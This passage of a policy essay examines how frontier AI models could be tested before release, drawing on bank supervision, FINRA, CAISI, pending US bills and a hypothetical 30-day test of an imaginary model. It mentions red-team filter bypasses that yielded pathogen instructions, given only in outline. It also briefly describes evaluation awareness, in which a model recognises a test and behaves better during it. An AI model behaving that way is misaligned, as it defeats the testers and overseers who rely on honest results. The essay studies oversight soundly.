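Long contact with one company makes capture more likely, and staff can keep a worry out of the records by discussing it in person. A team that studies one developer may also overlook a danger building up across all of them. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* tries to solve that last problem by borrowing from Basel III, the international rules on bank capital. Developers would report dangerous abilities and security breaches to a government clearing house, which would alert the people best placed to defend against them. Changes in certain scores, including one for how robustly a model behaves as intended,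 would automatically require developers to strengthen their safeguards. But automatic triggers failed at SVB, and capital is much easier to measure than a model's good behaviour.

### An industry body with a government supervisor

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join and fund it. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules and hears appeals against its decisions.

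Several influential people want a similar body for AI. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) traces the idea from a proposal Thomas made in April. Google adopted the structure in a June white paper and called the body a FARO. In July, Google DeepMind chief Demis Hassabis called in an essay for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, and told Axios he wanted it working by the end of the year. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC.

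The last reported step also came in July, when Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the Treasury plan. The accord that Trump and technology executives signed in September included a planned safety board, but the accord is voluntary and can't require developers to take part.

Thomas's proposal, which is more detailed than the others, would replace the improvised restrictions of June with a statute. American developers with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, would have to join a supervisory body. Its staff would examine each developer's practices, from choosing training data to monitoring models after release. Developers could not deploy a model, even internally, until it had passed safety tests.

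A developer that disputed a finding would first try to reach a settlement. If that failed, it would get a formal ruling, which it could appeal to the body's board, then to the government supervisor and finally to a federal court. The body would impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, and leave suspensions and large fines to the supervisor. Thomas doesn't explain who could read the examiners' findings, which is an important gap because people from rival developers would sit on the board that hears appeals.

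Thomas would build the supervisor around CAISI's model testers and keep it in the Commerce Department, but separate it from NIST, which doesn't regulate anyone. The supervisor could ask the industry body to write a rule on a particular danger by a set date, and write its own if the response was inadequate. The body could pay engineers about $1 million a year. A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund it, and those companies would pass the cost on to their customers.

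### After *Trump v. Slaughter*

Thomas turns to a private body for independence because Congress can no longer be sure of making an agency independent of the president. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without accusing her of misconduct. The law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court had upheld that limit in 1935 but struck it down in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026.

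Thomas takes this to mean that the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies generally. Tarullo suggests that the Fed may be an exception. The Fed's governors serve 14-year terms, and the law lets a president remove them only for cause. In *Trump v. Wilcox*, an emergency ruling from May 2025, the Court called the Fed a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" in the tradition of the country's first central banks. A new AI agency would have no such history, so Congress probably couldn't protect its leaders by copying the Fed's statute.

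The Fed is also less protected as a supervisor than as a central bank. Executive Order 14215, the February 2025 order on White House review of agency rules, covers the Fed's supervision of banks as well as its banking rules. The order requires independent agencies to consult White House officials about their priorities, and forbids federal employees from presenting a reading of the law as the government's position if it contradicts the president's or the attorney general's.

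An AI agency would presumably come under the same order. If the agency's lawyers thought the statute covered a favoured developer's model and the attorney general disagreed, the agency would have to defer, even though the order doesn't tell examiners what to find.

### How independent would a private board be?

Under Thomas's plan, board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board, not the president, could remove them. But the president would control the supervising agency, which would approve the body's rules and budget, hear appeals, veto new board members and punish the body for failing to do its job. A White House that wanted leniency could have the supervisor reject a strict rule or overturn a finding. Thomas would require the supervisor to explain its decisions on rules and would allow disputes to go to court, which would make interference easier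 to see but wouldn't prevent it.

Congress can't simply take those powers away from the supervisor, because courts don't let a private body exercise government power on its own. In a 2024 case brought by the brokerage Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC reviewed the decision. A developer could make a similar argument if the AI body barred its model.

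Calling a board private may not protect it from presidential control. Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies, as a private non-profit corporation. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated its members as government officers and struck down their protection from being removed at will. In 2021, a few months after a change of president, the SEC dismissed the board's chairman. The courts might treat Thomas's board differently because it would mostly choose its own members, while the SEC appoints the accounting board's. A president would probably find Thomas's board harder to control than an agency head, but its independence would depend on how the courts ruled.

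Thomas's board would also be closer to the companies than an agency would. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three, similar to FINRA's board, which has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. However, a new independent member would need the support of a majority of each group. Thomas wants people whom both sides respect, but this rule would let developers block anyone they expected to be strict.

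The funding has a similar weakness. Google and Microsoft sell computing power and also train their own models, so much of the levy would come from companies the body was supposed to examine. Employees on loan from developers would also sit on the committees that draft the rules.

Thomas replies that each developer will want the body to scrutinise its rivals, and that the supervisor can step in if the body fails to do so. Rivalry may well help when one company is breaking a rule that the others follow, but it won't help when every developer would gain from a weak rule, as they might with limits on using new models internally. Five companies could easily recognise this shared interest.

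The high salaries are an advantage, because they would do more than any cooling-off period or rotation scheme to keep good testers from leaving for a developer. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary regulator the same freedom over pay and funding, but says it never has. That overlooks the OCC, which is funded by fees from banks and sets its own pay scales, though its salaries are far below $1 million. A better-paid government agency is therefore more plausible than Thomas suggests, though it would still lack protection from the president.

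### Bills in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* comes closer than any other bill to compulsory government testing. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would require the Energy Department to set up a testing programme. According to summaries by PolicySoup and LegisLetter, developers would have to take part and hand over code, weights and training data on request, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. A developer that didn't comply could not release its model, though the ban appears to depend on taking part in the tests, not on passing them.

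The two senators pressed for a vote in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into public websites (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November election, and Trump dismissed warnings about AI taking over the world as a hoax. A wider draft from the office of Senator Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, also contains a compulsory evaluation programme, as well as rules on children's online safety.

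The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) relies on private verifiers instead. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House in July 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on its abilities and risks by the time of release. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier could see the developer's unredacted records at any time, but the developer could redact its published version to protect trade secrets or security.

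A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The bill defines a catastrophic incident as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

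Anthropic had none of this when it lost Fable 5. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. They might still try to use export controls by citing a different reason, such as the danger that foreign spies would use the model.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a verifier to disclose its funding sources and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give verifiers a reason to report problems. However, developers would choose their own verifiers, and a verifier known to be strict might find few customers.

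The government would remain weak under the bill. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, points out that the bill gives officials no power to demand documents, provides no money, and leaves the Commerce Secretary free to ignore a verifier's referral. The Secretary would also appoint the official in charge, who would have no fixed term. The analysis also criticises the bill for omitting whistleblower protections, without which an employee could lose their job for reporting a dangerous model to the government.

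LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* records that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July. Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

Senate Republican leader John Thune has been negotiating a separate bill with Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the bill would let the government block a release, subject to challenge in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary might also be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing, but the negotiators had not agreed who would run the tests.

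| | Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Senate talks, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Energy Department | Developers and licensed private verifiers | In dispute |
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ training operations | The same, plus revenue and spending for the strictest duties | The most advanced capabilities |
| What examiners can demand | Code, weights and training data | Verifiers can see all relevant records; officials get reports | Possibly proof of reasonable precautions |
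| Effect on a release | No release without taking part | Temporary suspension for imminent catastrophic risk | Government could block it |
| Status | In a Senate committee | In two House committees; update announced | No published text |

Other proposals partly overlap with this one. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). A House bill from Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in an emergency, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), but this power does not provide for testing before release.

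Any of these bills that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposes that the government examine models first and bring in private verifiers later. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* argues that private firms can't do this work yet because it has no established market. In the final phase of ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the government would assign one verifier to each kind of risk, and developers could choose some verifiers themselves. Having the government assign verifiers would deal with the FRONTIER Act's problem of developers shopping for a lenient one, but it would also give political superiors a say in who examines a company they favour or dislike.

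### The case against compulsion

Compulsory testing before release delays useful products as well as dangerous ones. Johnson told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law is meant to limit the delay. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models but could not block them, and a developer could release its model once a deadline had passed. The deadline safeguards against needless delay only if CAISI has enough staff to meet it. Otherwise, dangerous models will also be released before CAISI has finished evaluating them.

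The science may not be ready for a legal test either. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objects that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint, including its evaluations for severe risks, rely on methods that nobody has developed yet. The FRONTIER Act does not specify a test but has verifiers judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about that, and a developer could challenge either answer.

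Even deciding which models to cover is difficult. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues against relying on the amount of computing power used in training. It gives the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the usual threshold. Models like it do better when given more time to work on each question, which a training threshold doesn't measure. It is also unclear how to count computing power when, for instance, a training run fails halfway and restarts, or one model generates the data for training another.

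Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or computing. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this advice by using spending to decide who needs a verifier, but its definition of a frontier model still depends on training. Officials could raise the threshold in that definition but not lower it, even though they would need to lower it if developers keep getting more ability out of less computing power.

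The difficulty of measuring AI risks is a better argument against automatic bans than against compulsory access. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a main purpose of regulation at this stage should be helping the public and the government understand the risks. An official who can read a developer's internal tests will learn something even if nobody has agreed on a passing score. The Risk Evaluation Act is closer to this approach than its critics might expect, because the developer's main duty is to take part in the evaluation.

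Mandatory membership could also entrench the largest developers, who can afford lawyers and compliance staff and would help write the rules in a FINRA-style body. Thomas answers that membership would cost very little compared with training a frontier model, and proposes that the supervisor, not the incumbents, decide who has to join. This is fairly convincing for a well-funded start-up, but less so for a small company that publishes its weights, because it would have to comply without the revenue that closed models bring in.

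Foreign and published models are the hardest to deal with. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that the comparison with bank supervisors does not hold across national borders, since a developer facing an expensive halt could move the work to another country. The paper suggests that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers could make supervision a condition of doing business with a developer. A company could still move its researchers abroad, but would find it harder to raise money or rent computers there without accepting the same terms.

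Thomas would stop American cloud companies from offering a foreign model until the industry body had certified it. The supervisor would keep a register of models with published weights that it had tested at public expense, and a company that used one would have to attest that it hadn't weakened the safeguards. Chinese developers would have to follow these rules but would get no vote on them. Thomas expects the rules to cover most business use, which accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk. They would do little to stop a criminal who had already downloaded the weights and ran the model on a private computer.

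## How the cases compare, and a worked design

Legislators who want to set up an AI supervisor can borrow from six existing arrangements. The table compares them on the five questions and adds two columns on independence.

| Arrangement | Legal footing | Who may see the results | Can the company refuse? | What examiners can compel | Effect on a release | Independence from the company | Independence from politics |
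|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank examination (OCC) | Statute | The bank and other regulators; the public sees final orders | No | Records and sworn testimony | No release to block, but can order changes or close the bank | Strong in law, weaker if examiners grow deferential | Partial: the Treasury can't intervene in a case, but the president can remove the Comptroller |
| CAISI | Unpublished agreements | The developer and other agencies | Yes | Nothing, as far as outsiders know | None of its own | Weak: access depends on goodwill | Weak: no legal barrier |
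| Executive Order 14409 | Executive order and unpublished framework | Agencies; developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Yes, at some risk | Nothing | None stated | Partial: needs the company's consent but not its money | Weak: White House officials take part |
| AISI | Non-binding memoranda | The developer and ministers; many published reports | Yes | Nothing | None | Partial: public money, but access by goodwill | Weak in law; no known interference with findings |
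| EU AI Office | EU regulation | The Commission, which need not publish | Not once the model is on the EU market | Documents, weights and internal access | Can request changes or withdrawal, backed by fines | Strong | Partial: commissioners can direct it, but national governments can't instruct them |
| Private evaluators | Contracts | The public, after redactions | Yes | Nothing | None | Partial: some take no payment, but the company can end access | Strong: no official directs them |

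None of the six has strong protection from both companies and politicians, though the OCC comes closest. Only a government can force a company to open its files, and the officials who use that power have political superiors. Private evaluators don't, but a company can deny them access.

No arrangement yet combines compulsory access with routine publication. AISI and the private evaluators publish the most, but they cannot compel companies to do anything, so publication is the main pressure they can apply. The OCC and the EU AI Office have other ways to make a company listen, so they can keep their findings private, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether they are doing their jobs.

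Distance from government also prevents elected representatives from checking a private evaluator's work. A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic in November about the redactions in METR's report on its research. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), declined to give the committee the full version and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Neither American testing scheme specifies a consequence for a bad result, but export-control officials outside both schemes have forced a model off the market. A developer deciding whether to submit a model therefore can't predict what would follow from a bad result.

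### When a developer stays away

Suppose that testing is voluntary and a developer cares only about money. Taking part delays its sales, exposes its secrets to a leak, and might produce a finding that forces repairs or frightens customers. In return, the developer gets a second opinion, some credibility and the goodwill of officials. It should join if

B > cd + pL + qA

where B is the benefit of taking part, c is the cost of a day's delay, d is the number of days, p is the chance of a leak, L is the cost of a leak, q is the chance of an adverse finding, and A is the cost of that finding.

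The figures in this example are invented. The review would delay the launch by ten days, at $2 million a day, and carry a 1% chance of a leak that would cost $500 million. The benefits of taking part are worth $40 million. Subtracting $20 million for the delay and $5 million for the risk of a leak leaves $15 million. An adverse finding would cost $100 million, so the developer should take part if it thinks the chance of one is below 15%.

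A developer whose tests went well might estimate the risk at 5% and expect to gain $10 million by joining. A rival whose staff keep getting around its filters might estimate the risk at 30% and expect to lose $15 million, so it would decline.

If competition raises the cost of delay to $2.5 million a day, the cutoff falls to 10%, and at $3 million a day it falls to 5%. Each increase drives out the remaining developers that expect the most trouble, so the scheme's results look better as it loses the models that most need testing.

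This reasoning assumes that developers know more about their models than outsiders do and that they all face the same costs. The first assumption is usually true because developers have tested their models for months. But a developer with a harmless model would also decline if each day of delay cost it $4 million, so a refusal doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. Customers who could see which developers had refused might still be suspicious, which would give developers another reason to join.

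A developer can also leave during the review. Suppose the first developer joins, and halfway through, the testers get past its filters. The developer now puts the chance of an adverse finding at 80%. Staying would cost it another $10 million in delay, $2.5 million in leak risk and $80 million in expected losses from an adverse finding. That is $92.5 million, against benefits of $40 million, so it will leave unless leaving costs more than the $52.5 million difference. If it can leave in secret, the public never learns that the testers found anything. METR gave companies this option in its spring pilot.

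The government can change the calculation with a reward, a penalty or milder consequences.

| Change to the scheme | Highest chance of an adverse finding at which a developer still joins |
|---|---|
| No change | 15% |
| $20 million reward for joining | 35% |
| $20 million reward only for a clean result | 29% |
| Milder consequences, so that an adverse finding costs $50 million | 30% |
| $30 million penalty for refusing | 45% |
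| $85 million penalty for refusing | 100% |

A reward for a clean result attracts fewer risky developers, because they don't expect to receive it. It would also give every developer another reason to argue with the testers. The testers' own pay shouldn't depend on the result either. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks evaluators to refuse any payment that depends on their findings.

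Officials could offer rewards such as government contracts, but then politicians could favour some companies over others. A legal benefit that every participant receives automatically would be safer.

A penalty must also be likely to be imposed. If a developer thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of paying a $600 million fine, it will treat the fine as a $60 million penalty. It would still refuse if it thought an adverse finding was more than 75% likely.

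The threat of export controls is a poor penalty for refusing pre-release testing because agreeing to testing doesn't remove the threat. Anthropic let the government test Fable 5 before launch, and the model was shut down anyway. If a developer is equally likely to face a shutdown whether it agrees or refuses, the threat gives it no reason to agree. Officials would get more cooperation from a smaller penalty that reliably applied only to companies that refused.

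### One model, thirty days

A law could make testing compulsory and still give developers most of the protections that banks have. Suppose Congress creates a testing agency, funds it with a levy on developers, and bars the responsible cabinet secretary from intervening in its cases, as it has done with the OCC. Larkfield, an imaginary developer, plans to release a model called Alder on day 31. The test results below are also imaginary.

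Under the EU's rule, Larkfield had to notify the agency within two weeks of learning that Alder would cross a size threshold, so the testers have had months to prepare. Ten days before they start, they send a letter like the one that opens a bank examination. It lists the documents, model versions and staff they want and, as the EU's AI Act requires, states a purpose and a deadline.

The 30-day limit comes from Executive Order 14409. It may be too short, but any limit protects Larkfield from a slow agency.

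On day 1 the testers get the finished product and a version without safeguards, both of which AISI asked for in 2024. They also get the software that turns Alder into an agent. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says better surrounding software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The weights stay on Larkfield's computers, just as bank examiners may now leave sensitive papers at the bank. Larkfield must switch off its logging of the tests, a rule taken from the EU.

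The testers record everything they request and how long it takes to arrive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar safeguard in a voluntary agreement. OpenAI can decline requests for more access, but Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected Transluce's conclusions. Larkfield can't legally refuse, but it could answer slowly, and the record would show the delay.

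On day 12 the testers report in an interim finding that six of their 40 attempts to get past Alder's filters produced what look like usable instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. Each tester writes down a conclusion before any manager edits the finding, a precaution that GAO's work on the OCC supports. The finding names the Larkfield executive who must respond and gives the date of the retest, because SVB's failure suggests that findings should include both.

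Larkfield has five days to reply. The EU normally allows ten working days, but that would use up half the examination. Larkfield argues that two of the six answers contain errors that would ruin the experiment. The testers' biologists agree and remove them. A note-taker records the discussion, as one regional Reserve Bank does when its staff vet findings.

Four successes in 40 attempts is a rate of 10%, but with so few attempts the true rate could be between about 3% and 24%. A 10% rate is bad for a safeguard because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting through at least once.

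On day 20 the agency issues its conclusions, which differ in force:

- A note tells Larkfield that Alder refuses too many harmless chemistry questions. Larkfield may ignore it, as a bank may ignore an informal comment.
- A required fix gives Larkfield 60 days to start reviewing suspicious accounts daily instead of weekly. It works like an MRA and doesn't affect the launch.
- A condition on release says that the public can't have Alder until its filters pass a retest of 100 attempts with no successes. Vetted organisations can have it on day 31, much as approved organisations got Mythos 5 back before the public got Fable 5.

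The condition does less damage than a full shutdown, which officials chose in June 2026. But Larkfield's new filter lets two dangerous answers through on day 28, and the company says it will release Alder on schedule anyway. A named official then has two days to decide whether to impose a short hold, which blocks all release for up to 14 days. She imposes it and gives written reasons.

This order is modeled on a bank regulator's temporary cease-and-desist order. The time limit and the rule that the hold lapses unless the agency finds something new both follow the FRONTIER Act.

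Larkfield appeals to a federal court on day 33, within the ten days a bank would have. It argues, as Anthropic did about Fable 5, that weaker models already on sale will give the same answers. The judge reads the dangerous material in private and asks the agency for a comparison. The agency shows that the other models leave out two essential steps, and the judge leaves the hold in place. Meanwhile, Larkfield improves the filter again, and the filter passes on day 39. Alder goes on sale the next day, nine days late.

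Passing doesn't prove that the filter is safe, because even after 100 failed attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 3%. The agency has to put that figure in its public summary, or customers will assume that Alder is harmless.

The law requires the agency to publish the summary 90 days after release. A fixed date would prevent a repeat of June 2026, when officials told CAISI to stop publishing. The summary gives the agency's methods, the level of access, the findings and what Larkfield did about them, but leaves out the prompts that worked. It also includes a redaction statement like those METR writes. In November METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and the agency could publish a similar one.

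An inspector general and the responsible congressional committees can read the full report in confidence. OpenAI has accepted a private version of this rule, under which Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A board committee can challenge the company's executives but can't tell the public whether a government tester gave in to pressure.

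Tests of the final version come too late to catch harm during development, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues. The agency would therefore also need to examine Larkfield between releases, just as bank examiners routinely examine banks.

### Three rules for the effect of a finding

Larkfield had to wait because the agency could order a hold. Under a weaker rule, the testers could only give advice. Another rule would require the developer to answer a serious finding in public before release. Each rule causes different harms when the tests are wrong.

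Suppose testers examine 100 models, ten of them dangerous. They catch eight of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag nine of the 90 safe ones, so more than half of their 17 warnings are false. Suppose also that developers fix half of the real problems when they get only advice, three-quarters when they must answer publicly, and all during a hold. These proportions are guesses.

| Rule | Dangerous models released unfixed | Cost of the nine false alarms |
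|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 6: two missed, four ignored | Small, because developers can ignore them |
| Duty to answer publicly | 4: two missed, two explained away | Nine public rebuttals and perhaps some lost sales |
| Hold of up to 14 days | 2, both missed | Up to 126 days of delay in total |

Making the testers' findings advisory is the safest rule when they raise false alarms, but a bad one when they are right and the developer has a reason not to listen. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. If the testers miss a danger, an advisory role can also do harm, because the developer can advertise that the government tested its model.

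A duty to answer makes a good warning harder to ignore, since customers, insurers and other researchers can judge the reply. It also lets a developer show that a warning is wrong. But a confident, technical reply may persuade people who can't check it, and a detailed public exchange about a real weakness could help attackers. The agency could let the developer put the dangerous details in a confidential annex. When testers miss a danger, the developer has nothing to answer, and the public may mistake the lack of a warning for approval.

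Only a hold stops a developer that has heard a warning and wants to release anyway. But at Larkfield's assumed $2 million a day, the 126 days of delay from false alarms would cost $252 million, and people who might have used the models to repair software or do research would also have to wait. Politicians could also misuse a hold against a company they dislike. The time limit reduces all of these harms, but it also reduces the benefit, because a developer that can't fix the problem in 14 days may be free to release the model.

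The two models whose dangers the testers miss are released under every rule. One reason testers miss dangers is evaluation awareness, meaning that a model can recognise a test and may behave better during it. Stronger powers over releases don't solve this, and may make the public more trusting, since people will assume officials would have stopped a dangerous model. Officials who expect blame for every missed danger may also start ordering holds on weak evidence.

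The choice between a hold and a duty to answer should depend partly on whether a mistake can be corrected. If Larkfield runs Alder on its own servers, it can improve the filters after release, so a duty to answer will often be enough. If it plans to publish the weights, nobody can recall them once they are out, and a two-week delay is minor compared with a permanent mistake. A sensible law would reserve holds for severe dangers and use the duty to answer for other serious findings.

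### What a contract can do and what needs a law

CAISI could adopt much of the Alder timetable without waiting for Congress. Its agreements could set dates for handing over both versions of a model, for the interim finding and for the developer's reply. A developer could also promise to answer serious findings publicly.

The recent private agreements contain other terms worth copying. Apollo Research says its agreement with OpenAI lets OpenAI request redactions of confidential information but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols that include conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and a dispute procedure. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee, or directly to the committee. CAISI could ask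 for the same route, which would let it reach people at a company who don't depend on the launch going ahead.

Some terms in these agreements would be bad for a government tester. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones outsiders know least about. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's embedded team. Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, whereas a bank examiner can question a bank's employees under oath. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which is a useful fallback.

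Companies can also deliver less than they voluntarily promise. In September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give embedded evaluators employee-level access. Mowshowitz argues that the November agreements don't fulfil the pledge, and Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI can reasonably call these pilots a first step, and Transluce expects broader access in 2027, but no one can make OpenAI grant it.

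A better contract could make CAISI's testing more transparent, but only a law can require a developer that won't sign to take part, or fine it for refusing. A contract could commit a developer to a 14-day hold, but a developer that expected a bad result could decline to renew the contract before its next model.

Protecting CAISI from politicians also requires a law, because the next Commerce Secretary could withdraw any promise not to intervene in its findings. Congress would have to bar intervention, secure the agency's funding and protect testers who report interference. A British-style criminal penalty for officials who leak trade secrets would give developers something in return.

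Britain would need similar legislation to give AISI a legal right to what it can now only request. The EU already has compulsory powers, but it would need to amend the AI Act to settle whether those powers cover unreleased models and to give the AI Office legal protection from the commissioners who direct it.

EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A developer knows which terms would work in practice, but it also has an interest in keeping examiners dependent on its consent. Legislators could test the proposal by asking what would happen if Anthropic wanted the evaluators to leave.

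After *Trump v. Slaughter*, even a well-drafted American law might not stop a president from dismissing the head of the testing agency. Congress could still require anyone who overrules a tester to sign a written explanation, and require the agency to publish its summary on a fixed date. A new head appointed to suppress a finding would then have to break the law or overrule the testers in writing.
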